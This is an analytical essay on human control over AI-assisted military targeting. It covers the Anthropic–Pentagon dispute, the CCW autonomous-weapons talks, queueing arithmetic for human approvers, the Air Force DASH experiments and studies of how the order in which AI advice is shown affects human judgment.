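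The demand for any lawful use was also central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, whose model Claude the military was already using. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that current models were not reliable enough to power weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using the model for either purpose, that the law already set its limits, and that a supplier could not dictate how it conducted operations. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic called this retaliation and sued. A federal judge in California provisionally blocked the measures in March, but an appeals court in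 Washington declined in April to suspend a parallel designation. Anthropic's limit on weapons applied to machines as deciders and did not bar Claude from helping staff prepare targets for a person to approve.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On the night of September 4, 2026, the convention's 128 member states agreed on basic elements for defining autonomous weapons and their use, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). The elements are conclusions in an expert group's report, not a treaty.

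The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Shortly before the group adopted its report, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained how to read the final version, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He said that a weapon counts because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. It can fall outside the description if the people conducting the attack have chosen a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. It is covered if they have named only a category and the system works out which objects belong to it.

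By that reading, the commander's authorization at six o'clock describes an autonomous attack, because it specifies only a category, "rocket launchers of a certain type on this road until noon," and the software picks the truck. If he had pointed to three particular launchers on a photograph, he would have made the selection himself. A system such as Maven also seems to fall outside the description, because it nominates targets but can't attack them.

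According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment for covered weapons. The organization's September 1 statement to the group, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), had called the draft's structure a valuable framework. The draft banned some systems, regulated others and stressed what humans must do when force is used.

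States disagree about how much the requirement of human control adds to existing law. Turkey stated for the record that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not mean constant direct control at every phase. It also said a weapon may act within mission limits that a human has authorized beforehand. If other governments read the text the same way, it permits advance authorization much as the US directive does.

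The negotiators also softened the wording on understanding. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), In den Bosch explains that one paragraph would no longer require states to ensure an understanding, because that was difficult to do, but only that the matter *can* be understood. This is a large change for the officer with four minutes, because documents in a contractor's office may make a weapon understandable even if she has never read them. In den Bosch also deleted another paragraph, because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and "should" might have weakened existing obligations.

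The Review Conference of November 16 to 20 then had to decide what to do with these elements. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules, but that the effort failed. The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. In the early hours of November 21, governments settled for giving the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument, so for now no state has a new obligation. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may also recommend the instrument's legal form, including a binding protocol.

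### The reported US–China understanding

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must take part in military decisions involving AI and that advanced systems must not decide independently on major military operations. Sky News Arabia reports that he gave no details of a written agreement, did not define "major military operations" and did not explain how compliance would be checked. China's defence ministry had said in March that relevant weapons must remain under human control, according to Outlook India.

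Unlike the Geneva elements, the understanding as Bessent described it concerns decisions, so it might cover software that only recommends. But an attack on one truck is probably not a major operation. A thousand such attacks in a day might be, and it isn't clear whether a human would then have to take part in each one or only in the order to begin. "Taking part" is equally vague, since it covers both an officer who approves a nomination in two seconds and one who spends an hour on the evidence.

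### A binding rule, or the law as it stands

Russia told a preparatory meeting for the conference that international law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. According to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate accepted that human control matters but said that each state should choose what form it takes. He added that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm from attacks. Turkey doesn't want the group's work to become even a step towards a binding instrument.

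The argument has some merit. Article 57 is demanding if people apply it seriously, and a treaty that the main developers refuse to join wouldn't restrain them. A more accurate weapon might also spare civilians whom a tired crew would have hit. But if each state chooses its own form of control, "human control" can describe almost any of the five orders. Austria warned at the same meeting that many national interpretations could undermine the law.

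Supporters of a binding rule also want prohibitions that go beyond existing law. In August, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions to the group's July draft. The first would forbid autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, for instance on wounded or surrendering soldiers. The second would allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles.

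Because of this second limit, it matters when a person decides. A purpose-built rocket launcher that is a military target at six o'clock is still one at ten, but a civilian vehicle is a lawful target only while someone is using it for military purposes, which can end within the hour. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to carrying civilians. If the commander had authorized attacks on flatbed trucks because the enemy was using them to move rockets, his decision could have been right when he made it but wrong by the time the software acted on it.

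In a statement after the conference, quoted by Anews, the ICRC said that 163 states had backed an October UN resolution calling for negotiations. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the September report. The case for a rule on targeting people is strong, because a machine that can't recognize surrender can't respect it, and "feasible" precautions are an inadequate safeguard against that. But neither of the ICRC's additions would apply to a recommender. An officer who receives a nomination from a headquarters system would still have to apply Article 57 and her own side's rules of engagement in however many minutes her commander allows.

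## How much time each order needs

A commander who sets those minutes has to budget two kinds of time. One is the time from detection until a decision can take effect, which must fit within the period when the target is open to attack. The other is the time the officer spends on each target, which limits how many targets she can consider in an hour. The next two parts use invented numbers to show the arithmetic.

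### Adding up the steps

Suppose staff need 60 minutes to prepare a nomination and an approver needs five to review it. Review takes up 8% of the 65-minute cycle. If software cuts preparation to one minute, the cycle shrinks to six minutes, and the same five-minute review makes up 83% of it. Halving the review would have shortened the original cycle by 4%, but it would shorten the new one by 42%, so anyone under orders to go faster will try to shorten the review first.

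The five orders arrange the steps differently. Suppose the software takes 10 seconds to classify the truck. The officer takes 60 seconds to study the video, 10 to record a view and 30 to check the nomination against what she saw. The weapon then needs 90 seconds to reach the road.

| Order | Steps that follow one another | Time to decision | Time to impact | Officer's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
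| Advice first | Classify, study, check | 100 seconds | 190 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Judgment first | Study while the software classifies, record, check | 100 seconds | 190 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Separate judgments | Study while the software classifies, record | 70 seconds | 160 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Veto with 60 seconds' notice | Classify, wait | 70 seconds | 160 seconds | 0 to 60 seconds |
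| Advance authorization | Classify | 10 seconds | 100 seconds | None at the time |

Each of the five orders fits into four minutes if the officer is free when the truck appears. Judgment first takes no longer than advice first here because she studies the video while the software works. In practice, people may study the video for more or less time once they know the software's label.

Now suppose another alert occupies her for the first 90 seconds. Under each of the three orders that need her answer, the truck reaches the trees before the weapon does. Under the veto, the weapon is on its way before she has looked at the video. In this example, the 90-second delay matters more than the choice among the first three orders.

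### What a queue does to review

Three approvers who each take five minutes per nomination can review 36 an hour. If software sends them 60 an hour, the backlog grows by 24 every hour. After four hours, 96 nominations are waiting, and a new one will wait two hours and forty minutes for review. The approvers can keep up only by cutting each review to three minutes.

Two more approvers would bring capacity to 60 an hour, but that still wouldn't be enough, because nominations don't arrive at even intervals. A standard formula from queueing theory can be used to work out how much spare capacity a staff needs. For one approver, the average time from a nomination's arrival to her decision is 1/(μ−λ) hours, where μ is the number she can review in an hour and λ is the number that arrive in an hour. The formula assumes that arrivals are random, that review times vary widely around their average, that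 she takes nominations in order, and that λ is smaller than μ. At five minutes each, she can review 12 an hour.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of her time in use | Average time to a decision | Decisions that take over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 22% |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 61% |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 78% |

When 11 nominations arrive per hour, she is still idle for five minutes of it on average, but the average nomination takes an hour to get through. If targets can be attacked for only 15 minutes, she decides on most of them too late. A headquarters that staffs its approval desk for the average load, with no slack, is in effect choosing these delays.

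Real staffs take urgent nominations first and throw out stale ones, which shortens the queue. But some nominations will then expire before anyone has read them. When that happens, the target escapes if the machine needs approval to attack, whereas under a veto arrangement the machine attacks it.

Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, expect approvers under this kind of pressure to improvise. They may approve nominations in bundles, defer to the machine without the required checks, or change its settings without permission so that it handles more cases alone. Any of these would clear the backlog, but would also move the machine from recommending toward deciding while the organization still reported a human in the loop. Hill and Gerras base this prediction on psychology and organizational theory, and have no figures on how often it happens. It is plausible, though, because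 an approver who gets 60 nominations an hour and can review only 12 has to deal with the other 48 some other way.

### Staff and throughput in the US Army and Central Command

The best-known measured gain is in staffing. In 2022, 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had required 2,000 people during the Iraq war in 2003, according to a report by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The figure comes from a 2024 analysis by the Center and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The two staffs worked nineteen years apart, with different sensors and communications, so Maven can't account for the whole difference. Staff counts also give little indication of how long anyone spent on a target or how many mistakes got through.

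Cukor said his people spent 3% of their time on analysis. If the same was true of the 2,000, their analysis added up to the full-time work of 60 people, which a staff of 20 can't match even if software does everything else. The comparison is rough, because Cukor was describing different people and some of the analysis in 2003 may have been duplicated. But it suggests that a saving on this scale can reduce the total human thought about targets, even if each person spends less time on clerical work.

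There is even less evidence from the war against Iran. On March 11, 2026, Admiral Cooper of Central Command wrote that advanced AI tools can turn processes that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". He didn't identify the processes in that passage or give an error rate. Stanley reported 2,000 targets in 96 hours, but that figure measures only output. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write only that news reports and Central Command's statements suggest AI made the tempo possible.

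### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Each lasted about two weeks, during which companies and an Air Force team wrote software for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons in a fight. The Air Force wants these tools and also measured them itself. The Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing helped run the experiments and collected data on the crews, and the press office of the 505th Command and Control Wing reported many of the results.

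*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first experiment. Crews worked through a simulated battle without help and then through a similar one with the new tools. Their average decision time fell seven-fold, the software produced three times as many valid solutions, and its errors were on par with human errors. Because the crews did the unaided run first, some of the gain may have come from practice.

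In the second experiment, the software matched weapons to targets that somebody had already identified. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports recommendations in under ten seconds, with accuracy on par with humans'. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes, but that not all of the software's plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather, and an expert has to look closely to catch them.

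The third experiment required complete courses of action, each a sequence of steps with the aircraft, fuel and support needed to carry them out. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) gives the results that officials have quoted most since.

| Experiment | People without the tools | With the software | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Baseline run | Decision time cut seven-fold | On par with people |
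| DASH 2, July 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | On par officially; some plans unworkable, according to Claude |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 97% of the best tool's options valid, against 48% of people's |

The 97% figure is for the best of several tools. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organizers had deliberately put the crews under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant was a junior airman with no experience of electronic warfare. The crews' 48% is therefore a poor estimate of how an experienced staff performs on familiar work. Ohlund also said that the company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data and translated the written guidance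 for its software beforehand. He added that producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward a plan that units can carry out, and that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The speed figures also measure different things. Claude's numbers for the second experiment make the software about 400 times faster per plan, while Ohlund put it at 16 times, as quoted in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026). The two figures can't describe the same stretch of work. Eight seconds is enough for software to generate ten plans but not for a person to read them. The smallest published gain, seven-fold in the first experiment, was in the decision time of people and software together. The tasks and tools differed, so the comparison proves little, but given the serial sum, one would expect a smaller gain when the measured time includes a person's decision.

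In the second experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Reading 6,000 solutions at ten seconds each would take nearly 17 hours, so in practice an officer would read only the few the software ranked highest.

The experiments also don't test the officer's hardest question, which is whether the truck is carrying a rocket launcher or irrigation pipes. They show that software can quickly propose what to do about a launcher, but the proposal is of no use if the truck is carrying pipes. The results reported so far from a follow-on experiment in May 2026 don't answer the question either. Ohlund told DefenseScoop afterward that decisions had again become much faster but that the data analysis was still under way.

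### Pressure from the threat and pressure from the list

An approver may be short of time because of the enemy or because of her own headquarters. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) calls the first inherent scarcity of time and the second induced scarcity. Its example of inherent scarcity is a nuclear attack warning. A missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, and the side under attack cannot extend that.

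Their example of time pressure created by superiors is Gaza, based on anonymous sources quoted by +972. One source said the targeting staff were "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Another said output rose from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. If those accounts are right, the reviewers were short of time because they worked for superiors who rewarded volume and could have given them more time.

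The approver's own side has created the time pressure if halving its target list would give her more time for each target.

Under imposed pressure, a commander can prepare more in advance, give the officer better tools, or choose an order in which the machine acts sooner. Under created pressure, he can instead raise the threshold, add approvers, or let less important nominations lapse. A commander who hands decisions to a machine because his approvers can't keep up with his own software has skipped these less drastic remedies.

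Hill and Gerras would object that in a high-intensity war the commander doesn't choose how much time he has. They are right about thirty missiles approaching a ship, because the enemy sets both the deadline and the number of decisions. A commander on land can also argue that each launcher he leaves alone may fire on his troops. That is a good reason to review launchers first, but not to rush the review of a building that will still be there tomorrow. Hill and Gerras conclude that machines able to kill without human intervention are probably inevitable, but their argument is much weaker for targets that can wait.

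### More targets, or more time for each

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, sees a danger in AI targeting even if the software makes no mistakes and every target is lawful. He developed the argument with the law professor Yuval Shany. The law of war doesn't oblige anyone to attack every lawful target, and armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't find and process more targets. In his illustration, a human staff identifies a hundred legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system generates fifty a day. As armies become able to find and process more targets, destruction can rise toward the most the law allows.

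Careful approval does not change this. An officer who reviews every nomination perfectly will find each one lawful and may approve them all. The staff's slowness had provided some of the restraint without anyone having to decide on it.

An army's attacks are also limited by its supply of weapons. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that faster artillery targeting will make units run out of ammunition quickly unless resupply speeds up too, and they propose using AI to speed it up. This supports Shereshevsky's worry, because removing one limit gives an army a reason to remove the next.

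He acknowledges that the argument is theoretical, and he leaves open whether an army in a bitter urban war would destroy less without such systems or would attack as much as its staff could manage. As one remedy, he and Shany consider presuming an AI-assisted strike unlawful if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. He acknowledges that "high value" is hard to define and that a defender might respond by hiding more of its forces among civilians.

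The usual reply is that commanders can spend the time they save on deliberation. In the first example in this section, if a commander gives the approver 15 of the 59 minutes saved on preparation, the approver has 20 minutes instead of five. The whole cycle then takes 21 minutes, still three times faster than before.

Amoroso and colleagues doubt that the machine leaves people with extra time. Writing about nuclear warning, they argue that good test results can't rule out a rare false alarm, that AI makes errors no person would make, and that people need time to understand how an opaque system reached its answer. Checking the output could take all the time the machine saved. Their argument is persuasive when one false alarm could start a nuclear war. For the truck, checking mostly means studying the video, which the officer would have had to do anyway, so more of the saved time should remain.

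There is very little evidence on where the time goes. The published DASH results cover speed, quantity and quality but don't break down how long people spent checking the software's proposals. In the Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*, Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist with the 711th Human Performance Wing, says the software lets battle managers "consider more options faster". That could mean better deliberation about one target, or less attention to each option. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, she adds that a well-designed team of people and software can free up an operator's cognitive resources, but the account gives no figures for what operators did with them.

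The disputed accounts from Gaza suggest that the time saved went into more targets, and there are no public figures on review times for Iran. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16, 2026, warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The most useful evidence would be the number of nominations and the minutes of review per nomination, before and after a headquarters adopted the software. If nominations rose but the number of approvers and the review time did not, that would show that the time saved had gone into nominating more targets.

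Without waiting for that evidence, a commander can set a minimum review time for each nomination and work out how many his staff can handle. Three approvers who spend five minutes on each nomination and are busy no more than 80% of the time can review about 29 an hour. If the software nominates 60 an hour, the commander has to find more approvers or decide which 31 will go without review and what the machine may do about them.

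## Showing the machine's advice before, after or apart from the person's judgment

For the 29 nominations an hour that an approver does review, the commander still has to decide whether and when the approver sees the software's answer. She can see it with the video (advice first), after recording her own view (judgment first) or not at all (separate judgments). In the truck example, reaching a decision took between 70 and 100 seconds, depending on the order. That difference is small, but the order can have a large effect on which mistakes go uncaught.

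Researchers have tested the effect of order by giving people the same cases and advice in different orders. All the experiments in this section are civilian, and participants judged things like criminal cases, X-rays and logic puzzles. The tests of order date from 2022 to 2024 and are best read as history, because their software was simpler than today's and some of it was fictitious. But their results concern how people respond to advice, which has probably changed less than the software.

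### Anchoring

People tend to rely too heavily on the first piece of information they receive and adjust too little when they learn more. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) cites research suggesting that people in a hurry stop adjusting sooner, because adjusting takes effort.

If the word "launcher" appears with the video, the officer starts from that answer and looks for something to rule it out. Without the label, she sees only long tubes on a flatbed truck in a farming valley. A blurred pipe coupling might then be enough to convince her that the tubes are pipes, but it might not change her mind if she started from "launcher".

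Anchoring on a machine's advice helps when the advice is correct, whereas automation bias by definition ends in a mistake. People can also anchor on their own first answer. An officer who judges before seeing the machine's advice therefore anchors on her own view instead of the machine's, which is an improvement only if her unaided judgment is sound.

### Guilty or innocent, before and after the advice

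In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people recruited online in Spain to judge three criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements, which all pointed to guilt or all to innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right about the first two cases and wrong about the last, and nobody told the participants how reliable it was.

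About half of the participants saw the machine's rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment (high, medium or low). The others gave their own judgment first and then confirmed or changed the machine's rating.

| What the researchers counted | Advice first | Judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment correct when the machine was wrong | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Own judgment correct in both cases when the machine was right | 63.2% | 35.1% |
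| Correct answer with the machine's wrong rating on the screen | 34.2% | 43.2% |

The judgment-first group gave their own view before seeing the rating for that case, so 66.2% is roughly how well people did unaided. The advice-first group had just seen a wrong rating, and far fewer of them got the case right, even though the rating was no longer on the screen. With correct advice, the ranking reversed. The 35.1% looks low because participants had to be right twice. Someone with a 59% chance on each case would get both right about 35% of the time.

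The last row matters most for anyone designing an approval procedure. After the judgment-first group saw the wrong rating, the number of people with the correct answer fell from 49 of 74 to 32. Their share of correct answers was still nine percentage points higher than the other group's, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

Only 25 of the 150 people ended up with the machine's wrong answer, and by subtraction another 67 settled on "medium". For the officer, "medium" corresponds to "can't tell", and its effect depends on the procedure. If an attack needs her approval, she still spares the truck when she shifts from a correct "not a launcher" to "can't tell". If the attack goes ahead unless she vetoes it, she may not stop it if she can't tell.

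Agudo and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 260 Spanish speakers, nine cases and a scale from 0 to 100. They removed the ambiguous witness statements, so the right verdict was obvious, and made the machine wrong in three cases. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the machine to guilt, people who saw the machine's rating before judging put the probability of guilt at 28.2 on average, while people who judged first put it at 18.1. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the machine to innocence, the averages were 70.8 and 79.8. Wrong advice therefore moved the average by nine or ten points even in easy cases, though the averages stayed on the correct side of the scale.

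The benefit of seeing correct advice first shrank to two to four points and was no longer statistically significant. When the ratings were wrong, the two groups did about equally badly. Only 29.5% of those who saw the advice first and 31.3% of those who judged first got all three cases right.

Recording a judgment before seeing the machine's advice protected that judgment from the machine's influence but did little to protect the final answer. Agudo and colleagues conclude that the person should judge first, the machine should give a second opinion, and a third party should settle disagreements. For strikes, a simple version would let the officer's "not a launcher" stand unless another person agrees to change it. Without such a rule, judging first mainly produces a record, which an investigator can still use to see whether the officer changed her mind after seeing the machine's label.

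### Radiologists who kept their first answer

Specialists may respond differently from people recruited online. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked which of 33 possible findings each showed. Software flagged the findings it rated as likely. Eleven radiologists saw the flags from the start. The other eight recorded a diagnosis first, then saw the flags and could revise it.

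The advice-first group reported 71% of the flagged findings and the judgment-first group 65%. Anchoring would predict a difference in this direction, but the difference is statistically significant only by the lenient threshold the researchers had chosen. More surprisingly, the judgment-first group revised only 70 of 10,560 findings, which is about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the software.

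That stubbornness had a drawback, because the software was right on 94% of findings, while the radiologists were right on 91% when they saw its advice first and 90% when they judged first. But it helped when the software was wrong. On findings where experts normally agree with one another, the judgment-first group was right in 66% of those cases, against 62% for the advice-first group. When the software was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. The study had so few participants that all these differences in accuracy are uncertain.

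Many of Agudo's participants gave up a correct answer when they saw the machine's, while the radiologists hardly changed their judgments. But in both experiments, hiding the advice at first gave more weight to the person's unaided view. This helps if the person is right more often than the machine on the cases at hand, and does harm otherwise. An officer who knows the valley's irrigation season should probably judge first. The case for judging first is weaker for a newcomer looking at grainy video, if the software has a good record on that kind of image.

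When the software flagged a life-threatening finding, the two groups reported it almost equally often (67% and 65%). The gap was much wider for less serious findings (76% and 65%). Perhaps people look harder when a mistake could kill the patient, which would be reassuring for high-stakes decisions. But the researchers thought of this comparison after seeing their results, and the radiologists had no deadline. They took a little over three minutes per X-ray on average, about the same in both groups.

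Fogliato and colleagues also found that the judgment-first group rated the advice as less useful. An approver who feels the same way may start recording "can't tell" every time just to get to the nomination. The approver would then be making the real judgment after seeing the advice, even though the written procedure hadn't changed. A commander can detect this by counting how often each officer records "can't tell".

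### What a timer changes

Swaroop and colleagues added time pressure. Their participants solved logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicine to sick aliens by following written rules. The software gave the best answer 60% of the time, a second-best answer 20% of the time and a wrong answer the other 20%. In the main experiment, with 316 people, some worked without a timer. Others saw one timer for the whole session and another that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle.

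| | Advice first | Judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Time per puzzle, no timer | 76 seconds | 79 seconds |
| Time per puzzle, with timer | 41 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accuracy score, with timer | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Bad advice repeated, no timer | 41% | 36% |
| Bad advice repeated, with timer | 59% | 44% |

Without a timer, the order made no significant difference to speed, accuracy or reliance on the machine. With a timer, people who saw the advice first were clearly faster and more likely to repeat the machine's wrong or second-best answers, but about as accurate.

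Equal accuracy matters less, though, when some errors are worse than others. The machine's answer was wrong or second-best in about 40 of every 100 puzzles. At the rates in the table, the advice-first group repeated about 24 of those answers and the judgment-first group about 18. The advice-first group must have made up for the extra six elsewhere, probably by accepting more good advice. These gains and losses cancel out in a puzzle score, but in targeting, some of the six would be attacks on the wrong vehicle, which finding a few more launchers would not undo.

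Judging before seeing the machine's advice took 14 seconds longer per puzzle under pressure, so a person working that way would finish about a quarter fewer puzzles in an hour. The same delay would hardly matter in a five-minute review. It is a serious drawback only when reviews are already very short, which is also when people in this experiment repeated the most bad advice.

The researchers also split participants in half by how often they repeated bad advice. On hard puzzles with a timer, the more reliant half scored 70% when they made their own judgment before seeing the advice, compared with 55% when they saw the advice first. The other half scored about the same in either order and were faster when they saw the advice first. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that one order may not suit every officer. Personality traits predicted reliance only weakly, and much less well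 than people's earlier answers did, so a questionnaire may not show who needs which order.

In another experiment, with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off during the session. People who had worked with a timer kept working fast after it was turned off. If officers do the same, giving them more time on a quiet night may not restore careful review.

There is some evidence that time pressure affects specialists too. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with software. Wrong advice overturned a correct assessment in about 7% of cases, with or without a ten-second countdown. But the countdown made the experts move further towards the software's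 estimate. The experiment did not vary the order of advice, so it shows only that specialists in a hurry may give a machine's advice more weight.

Early advice probably sways targeting staffs too, because it swayed both lay people and specialists in very different tasks. The percentages may not apply to them, though, because none of these participants worked for a superior who wanted the target struck or faced an enemy who was building dummy launchers to fool the software. The participants also had not spent months training with the system, which might have taught them where it fails.

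### Separate judgments and a tie-break

If the officer and the machine judge separately, neither can anchor on the other's answer, but their disagreements must then be resolved. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) study one rule for doing this, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and a machine judge the same case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides.

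Let p_H be the probability that a person is right and p_AI the probability that the machine is right, and assume that all errors are independent. The final answer can be correct in three ways:

- The first person and the machine are both right, with probability p_H·p_AI.
- The first person is right, the machine is wrong, and the second person is right, with probability p_H(1−p_AI)p_H.
- The first person is wrong, the machine is right, and the second person is right, with probability (1−p_H)p_AI·p_H.

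The accuracy of the whole arrangement is the sum:

p_H·p_AI + p_H(1−p_AI)p_H + (1−p_H)p_AI·p_H

If people are right 80% of the time and the machine 90%, the share of correct decisions is 0.72 + 0.064 + 0.144 = 0.928. This is higher than for either the person or the machine alone, even though the second person, who breaks ties, is no more accurate than the first. This works because when the first person and the machine agree, they are right about 97% of the time (0.72 out of 0.74). The second person decides the other 26% of cases.

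The researchers tested the rule on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. In all ten, the rule was more accurate than giving people the machine's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. The tie-breaker was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The gain came from disagreements in which the machine was right. People who received correct advice against their own view adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas independent tie-breakers sided with the machine in 71% of such cases. When the machine was wrong, tie-breakers did worse, rejecting its error only 47% of the time, while people who saw its advice kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases. Cases that a machine gets wrong are often hard for people too, and the tie-breaker had no earlier judgment to hold on to.

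As a result, when the machine was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than people with advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people working alone. The tree was still more accurate overall because the machine was right in 77% of cases, and in those cases the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than people with advice. If those gains and losses stayed the same, the tree would lose its advantage once the machine's accuracy fell to about 53%. New camouflage might reduce the software's accuracy that far in one sector before anyone noticed.

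Berger and colleagues simulated the tree by pairing judgments that people had already made for other studies, so none of those people knew that a colleague would break ties. In several of the datasets, people recorded their own view before seeing the advice, so the comparison covers judgment first as well as advice first.

The tree's advantage does not seem to come only from sometimes using a second person. In six datasets in the companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), the tree beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments.

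However, the machine alone did better still in all six, contrary to what the formula gives for 0.8 and 0.9. The formula assumes independent errors, but people and machines in these datasets agreed more often than their accuracy alone would explain. If only accuracy matters, this is an argument for leaving people out. The argument is weaker for strikes, because the researchers could check the machine against correct answers, and a staff facing a new kind of decoy cannot. People also have a duty to verify a target, regardless of average accuracy.

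### When a wrong strike is worse than a missed one

The tree treats both kinds of error alike. If the first officer sees pipes, but the software reports a launcher and a second officer also sees a launcher, the attack on the truck goes ahead over the first officer's objection. A stricter rule allows an attack only if the first officer and the software both identify a launcher. If they disagree, there is no attack unless new evidence arrives.

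Suppose the officer mistakes 10% of ordinary vehicles for launchers and the machine mistakes 5%. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 0.5% of these vehicles (0.10 × 0.05). Under the strict rule, five of every thousand ordinary vehicles would be approved for attack, instead of 50 with the machine alone.

But their errors are unlikely to be independent if both judge from the same video. Poor light or a tarpaulin that hides the couplings can mislead both. If half of the machine's false alarms also fool the officer, the joint rate is 2.5% (0.05 × 0.5), five times the rate for independent errors. If all of them do, it is 5%, and her agreement adds no protection.

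The strict rule also misses launchers. If the officer and the machine each independently recognize 90% of them, both recognize only 81%, so the rule misses 19 of every 100, compared with 10 for either alone.

The next table applies these invented rates to the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them launchers. In the row on shared errors, the officer repeats half of the machine's false alarms and half of its misses.

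| Rule | Launchers approved, of 100 | Ordinary vehicles approved, of 9,900 | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 90 | 495 | 85% |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 81 | 50 | 38% |
| Both must agree, half of the machine's errors shared | 85 | 248 | 74% |
| Second officer breaks ties, independent errors | 97 | 188 | 66% |

The tie-break finds 16 more launchers than the strict rule but also approves nearly 140 more ordinary vehicles, which is between eight and nine wrong approvals for each additional launcher. That ratio might be acceptable if an approval only sent a drone for a closer look, but it is indefensible if an approval releases a weapon.

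Launchers are so rare that more than a third of approvals are wrong, even under the strict rule and when errors are independent. Two fallible assessments of a video do not justify an attack in such a sector without another kind of evidence.

The officer and the software can also share errors from sources that nobody in the operations room thinks about. Both may rely on an old map that shows a depot where there is now a farm cooperative. If developers trained the software on the staff's past answers, as developers did with analysts' answers in the XVIII Airborne Corps, it may have learned the staff's habits along with their skills. Giving the officer and the software different material helps. For example, the officer could work from the video while the software uses radar and the truck's route.

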